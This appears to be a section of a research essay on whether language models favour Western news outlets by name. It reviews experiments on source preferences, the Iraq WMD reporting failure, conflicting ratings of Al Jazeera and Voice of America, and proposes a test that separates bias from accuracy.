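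DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users of X add to misleading posts. An assistant that reads one of those pages could pick up the network's claims without visiting a Pravda site.

### Whether models trust an outlet by its name

A language model usually receives the publisher's name along with the text of a page. If models give Reuters more weight than Xinhua because of the name, the same report could affect the answer differently depending on which name it carries. Researchers can test this by changing the name and keeping the text the same.

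*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outlet names affect the judgments of 12 small or medium-sized models from American, French and Chinese companies. The researchers had a language model write pairs of news stories with the same content in different words, attached the names of two outlets, and asked each tested model which story showed higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose each outlet about half the time, averaged over many pairs and both orders of presentation. Several models instead strongly preferred certain outlets, and the larger models had the strongest preferences.

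Models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking. Khan and colleagues think this may come from the web text the models share, which fits explanations based on the source mix. But later training matters too, since two models built from the same Llama base, one tuned by Meta and the other by DeepSeek, had markedly different preferences.

The researchers then used real articles, asking each model to choose between a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning report on each of 3,855 news events. Showing the outlets' names changed the choices substantially. Swapping the names changed them again, and models would choose a right-leaning report if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

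How often an outlet appears in training text does not seem to explain its rank, which may depend more on what the text says about the outlet. Khan and colleagues searched ten training collections for outlets' names near the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high.

Khan and colleagues also assembled 20 outlets each from the United States, Europe and China, which is closer to the geopolitical question. But their experiment with swapped outlet names compared left- and right-leaning American outlets, and a preference for CNN over Fox News does not show how a model would treat CNN and CGTN.

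#### Invented outlets and repeated claims

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether language models favour some types of source over others. They used invented sources because a model might react to a real outlet's reputation rather than to its type. They gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about a fictional person, place or organisation, such as two dates of birth. They first measured the probability of each answer without sources, then attributed one claim to, for example, a government agency and the other to a newspaper, and measured how the probabilities changed.

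All the models preferred a fact with a source to one without. Most ranked governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation. Since the governments were fictional, their high ranking cannot reflect a preference for Western ones. This suggests that models might find a ministry's website more credible simply because it is official, whether the ministry is in Washington or Beijing. The effect may be weaker for political claims, because a foreign ministry is not the best source for who started a war in the way that a civil registry is for a date of birth.

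These preferences could reverse when the less trusted source's claim appeared more than once. Pravda's many sites and China's shared scripts both produce this kind of repetition, as do Western news agencies whose reports appear in hundreds of newspapers. Schuster and colleagues used extra training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent while keeping at least 72.5 percent of the models' original source preferences.

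*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) gave four models three reports of the same claim and measured how often they accepted it, with and without the names of famous Western news outlets. When the three reports were identical, labelling them Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered acceptance from 76 to 50 percent for Gemini Pro and from 90 to 55 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4, while the other two models barely changed. The paper suggests this was because identical text from three rivals looked suspicious. When the wording differed between reports, the names made no difference, and Gemini Pro accepted nearly every claim with or without them.

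The two results are compatible, because choosing the better of two stories is a different task from deciding whether to believe one. But they make it unlikely that a well-known Western name always increases a model's trust. Source labels may also influence models no more than they influence people. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) concludes that the labels bias people more than models in judgments of faulty arguments.

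These experiments recorded which claimant, story or fact the model chose, but not how it worded its answer. To test framing, researchers could give an assistant one report saying that Russia "annexed" Crimea and another saying that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, attribute them to Reuters and TASS, and then swap the names. If the assistant's verb changed with the swap, it would be relying on the outlet's reputation. If it wrote "annexed" every time, the wording would probably come from training, and the retrieved sources would matter mainly for the facts.

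## Whether preferring Western outlets is bias or accuracy

Some models treat a news story as more reliable when it carries a particular outlet's name. One view is that this preference reflects accuracy rather than bias if the favoured outlets are right more often, even when most of them are Western.

An example with invented figures makes this defence exact. Suppose that, on questions with two possible answers, a Western outlet is right 90 percent of the time and a non-Western outlet 75 percent, and that their errors are independent. Only the Western outlet is right in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5 percent of cases, and only the other is right in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5 percent. When the two contradict each other, the odds are therefore 3 to 1 in favour of the Western outlet. If both had the same record, the odds would be even, and consistently preferring the Western outlet would be bias.

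The defence also requires the weighting of outlets to depend on their accuracy. It does not apply to the GPT-3 quality filter, for example, which scored reliable and unreliable outlets about the same.

### The evidence for the defence

The best evidence that news sites differ in quality is that people who rate them tend to agree. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 web domains. The correlations between sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. After the researchers estimated the missing ratings, a single underlying score accounted for 68 percent of the variation. On that score, which runs from 0 to 1, Reuters got 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and the health site Natural News 0.00. The researchers conclude that the differences in quality may be real.

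The six sets are not fully independent, however. The Iffy index takes its list of unreliable sites from Media Bias Fact Check, which is also one of the six, and a third set combines existing lists. The professional fact-checkers' set covers only 60 domains.

The correlations are also most informative about the extremes. Raters can agree that Reuters is better than Infowars but disagree about how Reuters compares with Xinhua. The published table of scores gives twenty example outlets, which don't include Xinhua, TASS or Al Jazeera. Raters also agree less about some opinionated sites. For example, Common Dreams, a left-wing American site, got 0.75 from Media Bias Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

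Fact-checkers also tend to agree about individual claims. *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) describes a Penn State study that found general agreement among four services, including Snopes and PolitiFact. Agreement on individual claims matters because an outlet's overall rating can hide differences in accuracy between its articles. Lin and colleagues point out that sites with low ratings often republish accurate reports from the Associated Press.

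Documented fabrications also support the view that preferring Western outlets reflects accuracy. NPR reported that the false story that Ukraine had damaged its own monastery appeared in Kremlin-aligned outlets as well as on social media. Another false story claimed that the mother-in-law of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a villa in Egypt. An editor on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard noted that most of the outlets that spread it already had poor ratings. The exception was the Middle East Monitor, which Wikipedia articles cite widely. The ratings had therefore identified most of the unreliable outlets in advance, though this is only one story.

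These cases are good reasons to distrust particular outlets, but they don't justify a model treating a Kenyan or Indonesian newspaper like RT if the newspaper has never invented a story.

### What the raters may share

The main objection is that the raters share a culture. If they all learned journalism in the same tradition, they may reward the same style of sourcing and overlook the same mistakes. Lin and colleagues accept that any bias common to all six sets of ratings would remain in the combined score. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* notes that one of the six raters, Ad Fontes Media, concentrates on the United States. Ratings by journalists in India, Brazil and Nigeria would be a stronger check than a seventh American set.

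Another objection is that raters often treat independence as a sign of accuracy, even though an independent newspaper can be wrong about a country where it has no reporters and a state agency can report accurately on an earthquake. Independence probably matters most when the government that might interfere has a stake in the story.

Finally, a reliable outlet still has to choose which facts to put first and whom to quote. The reporting on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion had all three problems.

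### Iraq's weapons, 2002 and 2003

In *The Times and Iraq* (2004), editors at The New York Times reviewed hundreds of the paper's articles and found several that had not been rigorous enough. Many of these relied partly on Iraqi exiles who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials who favoured intervention then often confirmed the exiles' accounts.

The most consequential example came from the US government rather than from exiles. On 8 September 2002 the paper's lead article reported the government's claim that Iraq was seeking aluminium tubes to make fuel for nuclear weapons. Hints of doubt appeared 1,700 words into the 3,600-word article. Five days later, the paper's reporters learned that the intelligence agencies disagreed about the tubes, but the paper put this deep inside an article on page A13. In January the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear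 programmes, challenged the claim, and the paper reported this on page A10.

PBS's *The New York Times WMD Coverage* reports that Vice President Dick Cheney cited the September article on television the day it appeared. Officials had supplied much of the story, which Cheney could then present as the newspaper's finding. Tom Rosenstiel, who ran a journalism research group, told PBS that the reporters had worked in a "closed circle", checking claims with people friendly to the original sources.

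When newspapers rely on the same source, their errors are not independent. Suppose five newspapers, each right nine times in ten, agree on a claim, and a sixth with the same record denies it. If their errors are independent, the odds favour the five by 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. If all five relied on the same official, they count as one source and the odds are even. A model that treats agreement between American newspapers as confirmation would have wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Okrent Lays Down a Challenge* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2004) describes the newspapers' coverage of that claim as part of a general failure of the American press.

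The September headline, "U.S. Says Hussein Intensified Quest for A-Bomb Parts", was also literally true, because the US government did say so, and a fact-checker could have passed it. Its fault was its emphasis, as Herman and Chomsky's account of official sources would predict. Susan Moeller, a media scholar, told PBS that the paper's stories about North Korean weapons had carried many caveats that its Iraq stories lacked.

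Iraq's government denied having weapons of mass destruction, and investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. But the government's record gave readers little reason to believe its denial, so trusting Iraqi media over American media would have been a poor rule, even though it would have given the right answer in this case. A better rule would have been to give less weight to each country's press on its own government's claims and more weight to the weapons inspectors. Wikipedia's editors already discount Xinhua in this way on subjects where the Chinese government has a stake.

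Defenders of the major Western newspapers can fairly reply that the *Times* publicly acknowledged its mistakes, and that another American news company, Knight Ridder, reported that officials had found no evidence at sites one defector identified. Publishing corrections is part of what makes an outlet reliable. But the note appeared more than twenty months after the article about the tubes. A model trained today can learn from the correction, while an assistant searching the news in late 2002 would have found only the original story and its follow-ups. One famous failure is also not enough to estimate an error rate for the *Times* or for Western newspapers generally.

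### Outlets that classifiers disagree about

Al Jazeera is the hardest case for anyone who wants a single list of trustworthy outlets:

| Classifier | Verdict | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's editors | Generally reliable, but biased on some subjects | Reputation for accuracy |
| State Media Monitor | State-controlled in every year from 2022 to 2026 | Funding, governance and editorial control |
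| FDD | State-aligned propaganda | Funding, ruling-family ties and Qatar's lack of press freedom |
| Ad Fontes Media | Reliable (40.75 out of 64) | Scores for articles |
| Media Bias Fact Check | Mixed factual reporting | Factual record and choice of stories |

Some of these verdicts are compatible because they are about different things. State Media Monitor's *The State Media Matrix*, for example, does not use accuracy as a criterion. State Media Monitor's *Al Jazeera Media Network (AJMN)* estimates that the Qatari state often supplies more than 90 percent of the network's funding, though the network publishes no detailed accounts. Members of the ruling family hold both top posts. The profile also acknowledges that the network's field reporting abroad is often praised, and describes Qatar's own affairs as effectively off limits.

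FDD relies on similar facts about ownership but calls the result propaganda. In its one example of a factual problem, ChatGPT wrote that Israel controlled "more than 50%" of Gaza, and cited an Al Jazeera article whose headline said that 70 percent had become "no-go zones". FDD calls this a serious factual divergence. The example does not show that Al Jazeera was wrong, because 70 percent is more than 50 percent, and a no-go zone may not be the same as territory under military control.

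The other two ratings both concern reliability, and they do conflict. Ad Fontes Media's *Al Jazeera Website Bias and Reliability* treats scores above 36 as generally good, while Media Bias Fact Check's *Al Jazeera* warns that the outlet is not always credible. High average agreement between raters is therefore little help in judging Al Jazeera, which assistants often cite on Gaza.

A single label for each news organization may also be too coarse. NewsGuard (2024) treats Al Jazeera's English and Arabic services as separate outlets and describes the English one as more restrained. A fair system might rely on the English service for an airstrike its reporters witnessed, look for a second source on who is responsible for the war, and avoid both services on Qatari politics.

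Voice of America (VOA) poses a different problem because its independence changed. State Media Monitor has rated VOA's parent agency as controlled since 2025, and its *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025) bases that rating on reported interference in VOA's journalism. In January 2026 NPR reported that an executive had urged editors at VOA's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise President Trump. Four VOA journalists have since alleged in court that managers made the broadcaster publish White House talking points almost word for word. The government has asked the court to dismiss the case.

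An outlet's loss of independence is a reason for caution about its later reports, but it does not make a 2019 article less accurate. This matters for training text because most of the VOA pages in it are older. The State Media Monitor also says that its rating covers only the agency's federal broadcasters, and that Radio Free Asia and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty need separate assessments. But Li and colleagues include both in their count of "controlled" American pages.

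The American broadcasters' earlier independence did not guarantee neutral framing either. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Falling silent* (2025), by a media researcher, credits them with editorial protections that state-controlled media lack, but also reports that the broadcasters had to carry government-mandated editorials. The researcher's own work, it adds, found that VOA's coverage stereotyped and neglected African nations.

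### Who writes the answer key

Any test of accuracy needs an answer key, and the key can contain the very preference being tested. In their experiments on disputed territories, Li and colleagues define factuality as agreement with Wikipedia. A model that reads state media and then departs from Wikipedia loses points, whether it has adopted a falsehood or a defensible position that Wikipedia's editors rejected. English Wikipedia's rules restrict the use of RT and TASS, so the key reflects one community's judgment about which outlets are reliable. Li and colleagues say they do not judge how truthful outlets are.

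This does not mean that the answer key always favours the West. "Which country does Crimea belong to?" could be a question about control or about legal recognition. Li and colleagues note that Russian media stress control, while Ukrainian media stress legal recognition. If the key is based on who controls a territory, it will mark "Russia" as correct for Crimea and penalise a model that follows most governments' legal position. A single score treats the choice between these two questions as a matter of fact.

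Researchers could test for bias and accuracy separately. They can check who administers Crimea, and how a particular country voted on it at the United Nations, without relying on Wikipedia to settle who the rightful owner is.

Ratings of outlets can also be treated as the correct answers. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, for instance, uses published ratings to classify the links in social media posts, which is a reasonable shortcut for a large study. But it would be circular to score an assistant's citations with those ratings and then use the high score to prove that its preference for Western outlets was accurate.

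### What a fair weighting would be

The right weighting depends on whether a question concerns a settled fact, a disputed fact or a choice of words.

For a settled fact, such as whether inspectors found weapons stockpiles in Iraq, a model should put the underlying evidence first and use news outlets mainly to find it. If it must rely on outlets, it should weight them by their record on similar subjects and count a report only once, however many outlets republish it. An outlet's nationality should make no difference once its record is known. If it has no record, press freedom in its country is a reasonable first guide to its reliability, but evidence about the outlet itself should soon replace that guide.

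For a **disputed fact**, such as the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes in late 2002, the model should also consider who had access to the evidence and who had an interest in the answer. It should discount Russian state media on Russian attacks, and American newspapers when they rely on anonymous American officials to make the case for an American war. The discounts need not be equal, since a newspaper that can publish facts that embarrass its government deserves a smaller one than a newspaper that cannot. The model should report who claims what and on what evidence, and leave the question open if the evidence doesn't settle it.

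An outlet's accuracy gives it little authority over word choice. Some words do contain facts that a model can check. The "re-" in "rejoined", for example, is supported by the fact that Crimea was part of the Russian republic of the Soviet Union until 1954, but the word leaves out the Russian troops. A model can state the events and then attribute the legal judgment in "annexed" to the governments and institutions that made it.

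Consistency across similar cases is a better standard for a model's wording than the number of outlets that use a term. Israel extended its law to the Golan Heights in 1981, and the United States recognised Israeli sovereignty there in 2019. If a model writes that Russia "annexed" Crimea but avoids the verb for the Golan, a relevant difference between the cases, other than the US position, should justify the choice. Researchers could compare a model's wording across many territories without first agreeing on a neutral vocabulary.

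### A test that could separate bias from accuracy

For factual questions, the most informative test would use cases in which Western and non-Western outlets disagreed and later evidence showed who was right. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers from several regions agree in advance on what counts as settling a question, such as physical evidence, released records or an admission against interest.
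2. They collect every qualifying disagreement they can find in a fixed period and record what each outlet reported at the time. The aluminium tubes would qualify, and so would false stories from Russian state media.
3. They calculate each outlet's accuracy by subject, separating stories in which its own government had a stake.
4. They give a model pairs of conflicting reports about invented events, attach real outlets' names, and then swap the names. Invented events are necessary because the model may already know how the real disputes ended.
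5. They compare the weight the model gives each name with the weight its record justifies.

With the invented figures from earlier, a model should put about 75 percent probability on the account from the outlet that is right 90 percent of the time. Putting 95 percent on it would give the outlet too much weight. The most revealing test would compare outlets with equal records, such as a British and an Indian newspaper that are both right 90 percent of the time. If the model gave the British paper's account 70 percent regardless of which story was attributed to it, and did the same across many such pairs, accuracy could not explain the preference. If the preference disappeared once the records matched, the accuracy defence would hold for that model, at least on factual questions.

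The sample would still be flawed, because evidence emerges more easily in some places than in others. American forces could search Iraq after the invasion, whereas outside investigators may never get comparable access to Xinjiang. Errors that favour a closed government are therefore more likely to stay unsettled and drop out of the test, which would make its media look more accurate than they are. On the other hand, many of the courts, laboratories and archives that settle such questions are Western, and some governments would reject their findings. Researchers could repeat the analysis without the cases that depend on any one country's institutions and see whether the outlets' records change.
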